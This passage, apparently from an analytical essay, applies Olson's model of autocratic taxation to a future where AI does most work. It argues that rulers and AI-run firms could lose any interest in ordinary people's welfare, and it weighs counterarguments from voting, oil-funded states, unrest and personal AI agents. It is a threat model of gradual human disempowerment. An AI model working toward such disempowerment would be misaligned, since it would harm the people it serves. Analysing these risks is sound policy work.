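| Losses in the economy, politics and culture will reinforce one another until people cannot reverse them | Conjecture |

Olson's model gives some support to the fourth premise. In the earlier example, each point of tax reduced income by one point because people worked less, and an autocrat did best with a rate of 50%. If machines did much of the work and each point of tax reduced income by only half a point, he would do best with a rate of 100%, which would leave everyone else with nothing. He would still want high output but would no longer need productive people to get it. If a school costs €1 and raises workers' output by €3, a ruler who takes half of all income gains €1.50, so he builds it. If AI does most jobs and the school raises output by only 40 cents, he gains 20 cents and does not build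 it.

An AI firm could have a large share of national income and still lack an encompassing interest in any useful sense. Olson's reciprocal rule assumes that the firm's income falls in proportion to everyone else's. If the firm sold mainly to governments and to other companies that also ran on AI, a policy could impoverish households without costing the firm much.

The main reason to doubt this conclusion is that citizens without jobs could still vote. Retired people do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. In McGuire and Olson's model, a majority with no earnings of its own would tax as heavily as the autocrat but share the proceeds among its members. Citizens without jobs could therefore live well on taxes paid by the owners of the machines, as long as elections still decided who governed. Pensioners are an imperfect comparison, because workers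 expect to grow old themselves.

States funded mainly by oil are another rough comparison, since their revenue depends little on most citizens' work. Norway has remained a democracy, though it was one before it found oil. The Gulf monarchies give their citizens generous benefits but no power to replace the ruler. Rulers can evidently look after people whose work they hardly need, but those people then depend on the ruler's goodwill or fear of unrest.

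People may also lose influence less smoothly than the argument requires. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. Widespread unemployment could instead cause unrest or restrictions that slow the technology. Voters rejected data centres in November 2026 after losing much less than their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues do not treat the outcome as inevitable, and they call for regulation, international co-ordination and ways to strengthen people's influence.

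Krier thinks agents that work for individuals would provide some of that influence by watching officials, auditing public spending and detecting capture. But he concedes a problem raised by the economist Daron Acemoglu, that a ruler cannot make a binding promise not to abuse power later, because nobody above the ruler can enforce it. Olson's kings had the same problem, but their subjects could respond by investing less. That response would not work for people whose work and savings no longer matter to the state. An agent could tell them that the government had broken its promise, but they would still need elections, courts or the ability to refuse co-operation to do anything about it.
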